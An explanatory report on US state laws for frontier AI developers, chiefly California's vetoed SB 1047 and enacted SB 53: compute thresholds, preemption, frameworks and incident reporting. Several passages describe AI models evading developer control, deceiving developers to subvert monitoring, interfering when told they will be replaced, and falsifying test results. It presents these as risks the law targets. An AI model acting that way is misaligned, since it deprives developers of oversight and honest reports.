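# State laws on frontier AI development, and the dispute over whether states may impose them

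## Rules on developing AI and rules on using it

State laws on frontier AI development put duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. California's governor signed the first in September 2025, New York's governor signed the second that December, and Illinois followed in 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, groups the three together as oversight laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

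All three laws raise the question of whether a state may tell a company how to build a model that people will use everywhere. A developer trains a model once and sells access to it across the country. The White House, some members of Congress and parts of the industry argue that the federal government should set the rules for such a product, or that state rules burden interstate commerce. The states and their defenders reply that these are ordinary public-safety laws.

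Much of the argument depends on whether a rule governs the development of AI or its use. A development rule imposes a legal duty on the maker of a model in how it trains, assesses, secures, internally uses or releases that model, regardless of what customers later do with it. A use rule imposes a legal duty tied to a particular application of AI, such as hiring, lending or chatbots for children. The constitutional dispute over development rules concerns a small share of the AI bills that state legislators propose. In October 2025 MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI bills in that year's sessions. Only a dozen, about one percent, were safety bills aimed at developers, and they came from nine states. Another 33 were broad consumer-protection bills, and 320 dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video).

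California also requires less than the phrase "how to build" suggests. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), says the bill sets no particular standards for developers' disclosures and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. The largest developers must then follow the plans they publish. So the state mostly holds companies to their own promises rather than dictating how they design their models.

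### One model, from training to a hiring tool

Suppose a company starts training a general-purpose language model with 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on 17 trillion tokens (the word fragments that make up its training text). Development rules apply to the company before the model is finished. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) defines a "frontier developer" to include anyone who has started training a model and intends to use enough computation to cross the statutory threshold, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws. During training, the main concern is theft, and the largest developers must publish how they protect the weights (the parameters' values) of unreleased models.

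The company next evaluates the model, testing whether it can, for example, give expert-level help with a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack without human supervision. Development rules cover how the company sets its danger thresholds and what it does when a model crosses one. The company's own engineers then start using the model, often before any customer can. Rules about hiring or lending don't apply at this stage because the model isn't being used for either, but development rules can. California, for example, requires the largest developers to send a state office summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use. When the company releases the model, it must publish a report on it.

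A software firm might buy access to a frontier model, adapt it with some extra training, and sell a tool that ranks résumés. This would not make the firm a frontier developer, because California's definition depends on how much computation the firm itself used. If an employer in Chicago licensed the tool, rules on using AI would apply. An Illinois statute that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups in hiring, and requires them to give notice that they use it. If the employer were in New York City, a local law would require an independent bias audit of the tool within the year before its use, and a public summary of the results.

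The two sets of duties overlap little. California would require the same framework and release report from the model's maker even if no employer ever bought the résumé tool. The maker could meet all those duties and still supply a model that ranks women below equally qualified men, because California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The employer would have to give applicants the same notice even if the tool ran on a small model that no frontier law covers.

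### Counting the operations

California's line between frontier models and the rest is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The number is a total for the whole of training, not a speed. Developers and outside analysts usually estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin, which Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, sets out. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Two plus four makes six. For the model above:

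6 × (1 × 10^12) × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26

That is two percent over the threshold. With 16.6 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.96 × 10^25, just under it. But SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good answers), so 5 × 10^23 operations of either would put the smaller run over the threshold.

Architecture matters more than these small margins. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network, and Epoch AI counts only the active part. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training would take about 1.02 × 10^25 operations. Its advertised size would be the same, but it would fall far outside California's definition.

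An analyst who knows the hardware but not the model can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve, typically 30 to 50 percent for large runs. A developer using chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and achieving 40 percent of it, would need roughly 29,000 chips running for 100 days to reach 10^26 operations. Outsiders seldom know all these inputs. Even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates have a 90 percent interval of a factor of three in either direction, and its "speculative" estimates have one of about 31. In practice, only the developer can tell whether a model near the threshold exceeds it.

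### Why lawmakers chose compute and revenue

Legislators wanted to impose duties on only a handful of companies and needed a way to identify them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, discusses the choice most fully. The best argument for using compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, simply to set a budget. A rule about how a company conducts training has to identify the company early, but test results arrive only once the model exists, and effects on society only after release. Methods of measuring compute are also fairly settled, and whoever runs the data center may be able to check the figure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and the European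 Union's AI Act had set one of 10^25.

Bommasani and colleagues were nonetheless wary of relying on compute. It is little help in predicting how widely people will use a model, and better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Developers also increasingly use computation when a model answers rather than when it learns, and they train models on text that other models wrote, which makes it unclear how much computation to count. SB 53's definition has no clause on computation used to generate such text. They advised against using compute alone, and suggested treating it at most as an easy first filter for deciding which developers to examine more closely.

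In California, revenue determines how heavy a frontier developer's duties are. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties than a smaller one. The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among the changes that responded to the bill's opponents, along with the exclusion of every model below the compute threshold.

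Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against using company size as a threshold. They argued that small firms, such as China's DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models, while a size test can cover a giant from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. California's two-step design avoids the second problem, because a bank with huge revenue but no frontier model has no obligations. It only partly addresses the first. A low-revenue company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a basic report and disclose critical safety incidents, but it need not write a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In the statute's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

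Compute thresholds have already missed more frontier models than forecasts suggested. Epoch AI identified Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year fell below 10^26, including some that had advanced the frontier. According to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the totals include reinforcement learning, so they match what California's statute counts.

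Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs by itself can miss capable models, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026, the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible. The law would also cover the mixture-of-experts version of the model above again, because that version exceeds the lower threshold by two percent.

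### Three constitutional ideas

A state needs no special grant of authority to pass a safety law, because the Constitution lists the federal government's powers and the Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states or the people. A state's general authority to protect health, safety and welfare is called the police power. It is the basis for building codes and medical licensing, as well as Illinois's hiring rule and California's frontier law. Other parts of the Constitution still limit this power. For instance, a state may not violate the First Amendment, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that mandatory disclosures can be challenged on that ground.

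Congress, by contrast, can legislate only under a power listed in the Constitution. The relevant one is its Article I power to regulate commerce "among the several States", which the Supreme Court has read broadly since the late 1930s. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Court upheld a federal limit on wheat that a farmer grew largely for use on his own farm, reasoning that many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. Under that reading, Congress could almost certainly write its own law for frontier models. This power does not by itself prevent states from regulating them too, because federal and state authority over commerce overlap. States often regulate nationally sold goods, subject to the dormant Commerce Clause, a court-made doctrine that limits state burdens on interstate commerce even where Congress has not acted.

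Under Article VI of the Constitution, federal law is "the supreme Law of the Land", so a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. This is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by barring states from regulating a subject. Courts can also infer preemption where federal rules fill a whole field, where a company cannot obey both laws at once, or where the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. A federal agency's regulation can also preempt state law if Congress gave the agency the authority to issue it. A president who wants states to stay out of a subject cannot preempt their laws without such a federal law or regulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules through June 2026 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), described the states as legislating "in the absence of a federal AI framework", while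 the administration was asking Congress for a framework that would override state laws.

Rules on using AI fit easily within this scheme. When a Chicago employer turns down a Chicago applicant, both the decision and the person the law protects are in Illinois. A rule on developing AI, by contrast, may govern a training run in a Texas data center, managed by engineers in California, for a model with customers in all fifty states. Opponents of the state laws base much of their case on that geography. Defenders argue that a cyberattack or an engineered disease could hurt people in any state, wherever the training took place.

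### Rules that fall in between

Some laws are harder to classify. California separately requires developers to post documentation about the data they used to train generative AI systems, which produce text, images and similar content. The requirement covers systems released since the start of 2022 and, according to the bill digest carried by CalMatters, applies when a developer makes a system publicly available to Californians. This is a development rule under the definition above, since it concerns how the developer trained the system and does not depend on what any customer does. But the digest's description of the duty does not include a threshold of 10^26 operations or mention catastrophe. Someone who objects to "frontier" laws might not object to this one, while a federal ban on state rules about AI "development" could override it.

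Liability for misuse is harder to classify. Suppose a customer uses a model to write ransomware, the attack shuts down a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer. The claim arises from the customer's use of the model, but to decide whether the developer was careless, a court would have to examine how it trained, tested and released the model. Other developers would then take the judgment into account when training their own models. Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by automated systems was similarly hard to classify, because it placed a duty of care on developers as well as on the businesses that deploy their systems.

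Chatbot makers often both build the underlying model and run the product. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, listed companion chatbots and mental health treatment among the applications that states were regulating separately from frontier models, and Utah already requires chatbots in various settings to identify themselves as synthetic. These are rules on use because they apply to a particular product and its audience. A company can satisfy the Utah requirement with a line of text on the screen, but a requirement that a chatbot respond safely to a suicidal teenager is harder to meet. The company might be able to add a filter around the model, or it might have to retrain the model, in which case one state's rule on use would change what customers in every other state receive. If a federal statute preempts state rules on development but not rules on use, judges will have to decide which category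 such a requirement falls into.

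## 2024 to mid-2025: California's first bill and its veto

California's legislature first tried to impose duties on frontier developers in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), written by state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. The bill passed at the end of August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. SB 53, which he signed a year later, mostly holds companies to their own safety plans. SB 1047 would also have let a court consider whether those plans were good enough.

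### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The earlier example, a run of 29,000 chips for 100 days, uses about 70 million chip-hours, so it would have met the cost test at any rental price above roughly $1.44 per chip-hour. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. From 2027 a state agency was to update the compute thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have been adjusted only for inflation.

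The bill focused on "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it; and other harms of comparable gravity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

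Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and tampering, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the company would test for critical harm, including harm from later modifications, and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the attorney general on request.

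Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill would have prohibited both release and use, whether by customers or by the company's own engineers.

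"Reasonable care" is a familiar standard from negligence law, and the bill directed courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. No single factor was conclusive, so a company that followed a weak protocol could still have lost in court.

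The bill would have required each developer, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted audit report. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's regulations and guidance.

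The attorney general could have sued for damages and for a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, rising to 30 percent for later violations. The penalties would have been available only if there was actual harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general could have sought an injunction without showing any of these. The bill would not have applied "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law".

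### Was the science ready?

Opponents called the bill premature. In an August 7 letter to Wiener, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected that the bill relied on safety standards and evaluations that did not yet exist and neglected present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). A coalition of industry groups and think tanks called the harms the bill targeted "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet misused a foundation model to cause mass casualties (NetChoice, *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom*, 2024).

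Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that a legislature that waited for settled standards would never act, and that separate bills dealt with deepfakes and discrimination. The final text partly supports him, because it required developers only to "consider" official guidance and industry practice. Missing guidance would not have made compliance impossible, but it would have made court rulings on what was reasonable harder to predict, a real drawback when penalties run to tens of millions of dollars.

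Four prominent academics thought the bill asked for very little. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, wrote that potentially catastrophic AI systems faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops. They pointed out that the bill required no license or government permission, relied on companies to assess their own risks, and did not make them strictly liable for a catastrophe.

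Anthropic (2024) took a position between the bill's supporters and opponents. It had asked for amendments, and the legislature adopted many of them, dropping a proposed Frontier Model Division and narrowing the state's power to act before harm occurred. The company then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, though it was not certain. It still worried about injunctions before any harm and about ambiguous rules for auditors.

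### Open models and downstream misuse

Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call (*Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024) that a developer could test its model properly and still be liable after someone else modified it. Lofgren feared that companies would stop releasing open models, and that a compulsory "kill switch" would deter anyone from building products on them.

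The kill-switch objection fails against the final text, which limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled and so excluded other people's copies of publicly released weights. Surman's objection is stronger, because the duty of reasonable care extended to "derivatives", including copies whose safeguards others had removed. A developer that released its weights would have had to consider such changes in advance, and few technical safeguards survive them. But a court could have held the developer liable only if it found that the developer had failed to take reasonable care.

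R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), another copy of the coalition letter, argues that the bill's fundamental problem is its regulation of "model development" and that no amendment could fix this. This objection to development rules in general would also apply to SB 53.

### How far the congressional letter called it a federal matter

On August 15, eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives urged Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him: Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They acknowledged it was "somewhat unusual" for sitting members of Congress to comment on a state bill, according to a news story reposted by iSideWith.

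In the passages quoted by Roll Call, the members criticized the bill on its merits and did not dispute that a state may legislate on the subject. They wrote that methods for managing AI risk were "still in their infancy", that the bill was skewed toward extreme scenarios, that developers could not control what users did with open models, and that the bill would endanger California's economy for little gain in safety.

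The letter's federal argument, as two of its signatories later described it, was narrower. It held that to stop people from making weapons of mass destruction, the country should rely on federal controls over the physical tools they would need. In a follow-up to the speaker of the state Assembly on August 19, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) repeated this argument and added a broader one. They wrote that they had fought to protect California's privacy and clean-air laws from preemption, but that on this subject "state legislative bodies should defer to the federal legislative efforts". They cited no federal law that overrode the bill, and described Congress as still working out its own scheme. Even this stronger letter therefore asked California to hold back as a matter of policy, and did not argue that the Constitution required it to.

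OpenAI (2024) separated federal from state subjects more sharply. It told Wiener that weapons risks were national-security matters, that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them, and that states would dilute that expertise if they competed for the same few specialists. It said states could still write rules on hiring bias and deepfakes. This division closely follows the one between regulating AI development and regulating its use.

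Supporters mostly agreed that a federal law would be better but doubted that Congress would pass one. Anthropic wrote that catastrophic risks "might be best handled at the federal level", but feared that Congress would not act in time. Bengio and colleagues called Congress gridlocked. Wiener noted that it had not passed a data privacy law either. As of mid-2026, Congress had still not passed a federal law on frontier AI.

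Lofgren and Eshoo also raised a practical objection that applied whether or not Congress acted. If California restricted the release of an open model, someone could release it in another state and Californians could download it. Wiener answered that the duties applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it trained its models. This addresses the threat that companies would leave, since few would give up the California market. It does much less about developers that do no business there, and it means California would be regulating training runs in other states.

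### What Newsom rejected

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was deployed in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

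Newsom was right that the bill could miss dangerous small models. The state agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but the $100 million floor would still have excluded cheaper models, however capable they became. Anthropic's disclosure in 2026 that most of its models that year fell below 10^26 operations strengthens the concern. But this is a reason to cover more developers or choose them differently, rather than to leave development unregulated.

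Newsom's complaint that the bill ignored where a model is deployed is harder to reconcile with any rule on development, because a duty that depends on the setting cannot apply before the model is trained. Taken literally, his criterion leads to rules on use. The complaint also fits the bill poorly, since compute determined which companies had to investigate their models' risks, while the ban on release depended on the risk they found. A model's usual setting also doesn't determine its risk, because a model used mostly to draft emails can still answer a question about pathogens.

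The rest of the message suggests that he probably did not mean to reject development rules in principle. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He disagreed with those who said California had no role in the national-security side of AI. He thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, provided it was based on evidence. In 2024 he rejected demanding duties triggered by size alone, but he later signed SB 53, which imposes lighter duties with much the same trigger, including the same compute threshold.

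Wiener said the veto meant that companies building an extremely powerful technology faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Newsom sought advice from the expert group whose views on thresholds appear above.

### The working group's answer, June 2025

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group. Its final report, published on June 17, 2025, took no position on any bill. In it, Bommasani and colleagues addressed the dispute over evidence, arguing that lawmakers need not wait for observed harm because modeling, adversarial tests and the history of other industries also count as evidence.

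The report also said that the evidence had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. These were test results and precautions rather than attacks, and the report called the evidence on such risks inconclusive. Still, the claim that the risks were "entirely theoretical" was harder to defend than it had been the previous August.

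The group's main recommendation was disclosure, because developers know far more about their models than anyone else and share little of it. In a 2024 index of major developers, the average transparency score was 47 percent on risks, 31 percent on measures to reduce them and 15 percent on the models' effects in use. Companies already had much of the missing information, so publishing it would be a relatively small burden. The report drew on the example of the tobacco industry, which told the public that the science on smoking was uncertain while its own research confirmed the harm. Weaker federal rules then preempted stronger state ones. The group did not accuse AI companies of the same motives. Because the tobacco example was chosen for its cover-ups, it can't establish how well a disclosure law would work, but it does show the harm a weak federal rule can do when it displaces state law.

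Developers can disclose only what they know, and they choose what to look for, so the group also wanted outside checking. Independent evaluators are more numerous and varied than a company's own staff, and they have no commercial stake in the result. But many companies can use their terms of service to ban researchers who expose flaws, so the report recommended a legal safe harbor for good-faith testing, like the protection some security researchers have.

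The group noted that existing whistleblower law mostly protects employees who report illegal conduct. A company that released a model in breach of its own safety policy might not break any law, so an employee who reported it could be unprotected. The group suggested that lawmakers consider protecting people who report risks in good faith, perhaps including contractors as well as employees.

The group recommended incident reporting because even a perfect safety policy would not prevent every harm. Lawmakers would have to decide which events count, what a report contains, who must file it and who sees it. One model was aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator so that people can report mistakes more freely. The group also wanted lawmakers to set thresholds based on the purpose of each duty, and to be able to replace a threshold's metric as well as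 its number, whereas SB 1047 would have let its agency change only the number.

### What survived in SB 53

Most of the duties that SB 53 kept from the vetoed bill require companies to disclose information to the public or the state, while most of those it dropped would have required them to meet an outside standard.

| Duty in SB 1047 | Its fate in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Written safety protocol | Survives as a published frontier AI framework for large developers |
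| Security against theft | Survives as disclosure: large developers describe how they protect unreleased weights |
| Testing before release | Survives as disclosure: large developers summarize their risk assessments |
| Incident reports | Survive, on different terms |
| Whistleblower protection | Survives |
| Annual independent audit | Disappears; large developers disclose their use of outside evaluators |
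| Ability to shut the model down | Disappears |
| Reasonable care, and no release at unreasonable risk | Disappears |
| Customer checks by computing clusters | Disappears |

Anthropic wrote in its 2024 letter that if a law required only transparency, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. Anthropic also wanted a stronger incentive, such as liability for catastrophes. SB 53 solves only part of this problem, because large developers still decide how much to promise.

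## September 2025: what California's SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. The act's main duties took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments made before he signed it removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, took contractors out of the whistleblower rules, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. How much the remaining duties require depends largely on how the act defines its terms.

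### Which models and companies the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies the threshold of 10^26 operations only to foundation models, which are trained on a broad data set, produce general output and can be adapted to many different tasks. A model that only forecasts the weather would fall outside the law however much computation its training took.

A model's total includes both its own training and the computation already spent on "a preceding foundation model" from which it was made. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, then turns it into a general assistant with another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The assistant's total is 1.1 × 10^26, so it is a frontier model. The developer also makes a coding model from the same base with 5 × 10^24 operations. The coding model's total is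 9.5 × 10^25, which remains below the threshold, because the assistant's extra training doesn't count toward a model that wasn't built from the assistant.

The text is less clear about a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. *More on SB 53* (2025), a critical newsletter post from the weeks before the final vote, argues that such a company has no duties, because a frontier developer is someone who has personally used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computation. A reader objected in the comments that the count includes the original training run, so even light fine-tuning of a frontier model would put the total over the threshold. The post has the better argument, because the clause about the original run explains how to count a model's computation, while the definition of a developer depends on what "the person" used.

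The $500 million test for a "large" developer uses revenue from the previous calendar year. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. The law may have covered others, since companies seldom publish their training compute. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, published the same month, put the number of models above the compute threshold at zero, which conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that Grok-3 had crossed it eleven months earlier.

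### Catastrophic risk

Most of the duties refer to "catastrophic risk", and the definition has two parts that must both be present. One is scale: the developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of the model, must carry a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing materially to a single incident above the 50-casualty or $1 billion threshold. The other is the way the harm comes about. The model must do one of the following:

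- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve both a certain scale of harm and one of three kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*, lists these as alternatives, which would make the law far broader than it is. For example, a model that autonomously steals a thousand dollars poses no catastrophic risk under the statute unless it could foreseeably steal on an enormous scale.

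The definition also leaves out some very large harms. LawAI notes that if a model threatened hundreds of lives through separate accidents at different times, the deaths might not come from a "single incident". LawAI also reads the definition as excluding any cyberattack that a human directs, however destructive. That reading may be too broad, since a person who gives a model one instruction and then leaves it to run arguably provides no meaningful supervision. But the definition probably does exclude an attack in which a criminal guides the model through each step.

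The statute also excludes risks from information publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the federal government's lawful activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

### The framework and the duty to follow it

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The document must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

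1. using national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting and testing the capability thresholds that tell it a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations according to the results;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally";
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
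6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new public report;
7. securing unreleased weights against theft or tampering, including by its own staff;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that the company carries all this out;
10. managing risk from its own use of its models, including models that get around oversight.

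Because the law requires a framework that "describes" the company's approach, a company that never used outside evaluators could probably satisfy the fifth item by saying so. But the company must also "comply with" its framework, which makes the commitments in it legally binding. If a framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every model's ability to help with biological weapons before release, and the company skips the test, it has broken California law even if the model turns out to be harmless.

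The company must review its framework at least once a year. When it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The statute does not settle which version binds the company before publication. A company accused of breaching its published framework might respond that it had changed the relevant passage a week earlier but had not yet published the change.

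### The report at release

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. A system card, the technical document that companies already tend to publish with a model, is enough if it contains this information.

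Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model when it lets an outside party use, modify or copy it, or build it into other software. Giving it to a third party mainly for development or evaluation does not count, so a company can send a model to outside testers without publishing anything. Its own employees can also use the model for months before a report is due.

A large developer's framework must explain how it decides whether a model is "substantially modified," which leaves that decision to the developer. *More on SB 53* raised the concern that if a stranger altered a model whose weights were public, the original developer might have to report on a version it had never seen. Business groups also asked for a clarification, but the legislature did not add one. The risk looks small, because the duty arises when a frontier developer deploys a modified version, and a stranger's release is not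 the original developer's deployment.

Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the unredacted safety protocol on request, but SB 53 has no such clause.

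### Risks from internal use

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses and sends to the office in writing. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. Companies submit the summaries confidentially through a secure portal, according to the office's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

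Because the law requires a summary of "any" assessment, a company that made none in a given quarter has nothing to summarize, although it may then be in breach of its framework. The law also does not specify what a summary must contain. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found little guidance on this anywhere and proposed four headings: what the model can do, how the company uses it, what safeguards it has, and who inside the company oversees it.

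The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that quarterly reports were unnecessary and that hackers or foreign governments might steal them. The statute limits access to the reports to staff with a specific need and exempts them from the state's public records law. These protections reduce the risk of theft but don't remove it, since the office will hold information about the most capable models before anyone outside the companies can use them. But the reports are summaries written by the companies, which can leave out details that would help a thief.

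### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, which the statute limits to four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or takes them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes "death or bodily injury".
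4. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This counts only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would not have to report it under the first item until somebody was hurt. Deception is the only item reportable before any harm occurs. The committee listed the injury requirement among the late changes, which reduced some categories to events "that actually result in harm".

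The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception. Developers sometimes build a test that gives a model a reason to deceive them, for instance by telling it that they will soon replace it and then giving it a chance to interfere. They need not report deception in such a test. The exception would not apply if the same model falsified its results in an ordinary test of programming skill. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* gives a similar example, a model that lies about how well safety controls are working during routine testing. When the exception does not apply, the developer must report the deception only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

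A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The committee explained that the faster notice goes to people who can respond on the spot, and that the developer must still report to the office within the 15 days.

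The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The trade groups complained that a company may not know all the facts after 15 days, but the law lets the company file an amended report later. Members of the public can also report incidents, although the office has to review only reports from developers. The office may share reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, and from January 2027 it must publish an anonymized summary every year. It may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard.

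### Whistleblowers

The law relies heavily on employees to report problems, because outsiders often won't be able to tell whether a company has followed its framework. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and it may not use a contract to prevent such reports. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate the problem.

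The whistleblower part of SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Read narrowly, that might mean a few people on the safety team. But this part defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the rest of the law does, and includes theft of model weights that damages only property. LawAI points out that almost anyone who works on information security could therefore qualify, and expects that a court may have to decide who is covered.

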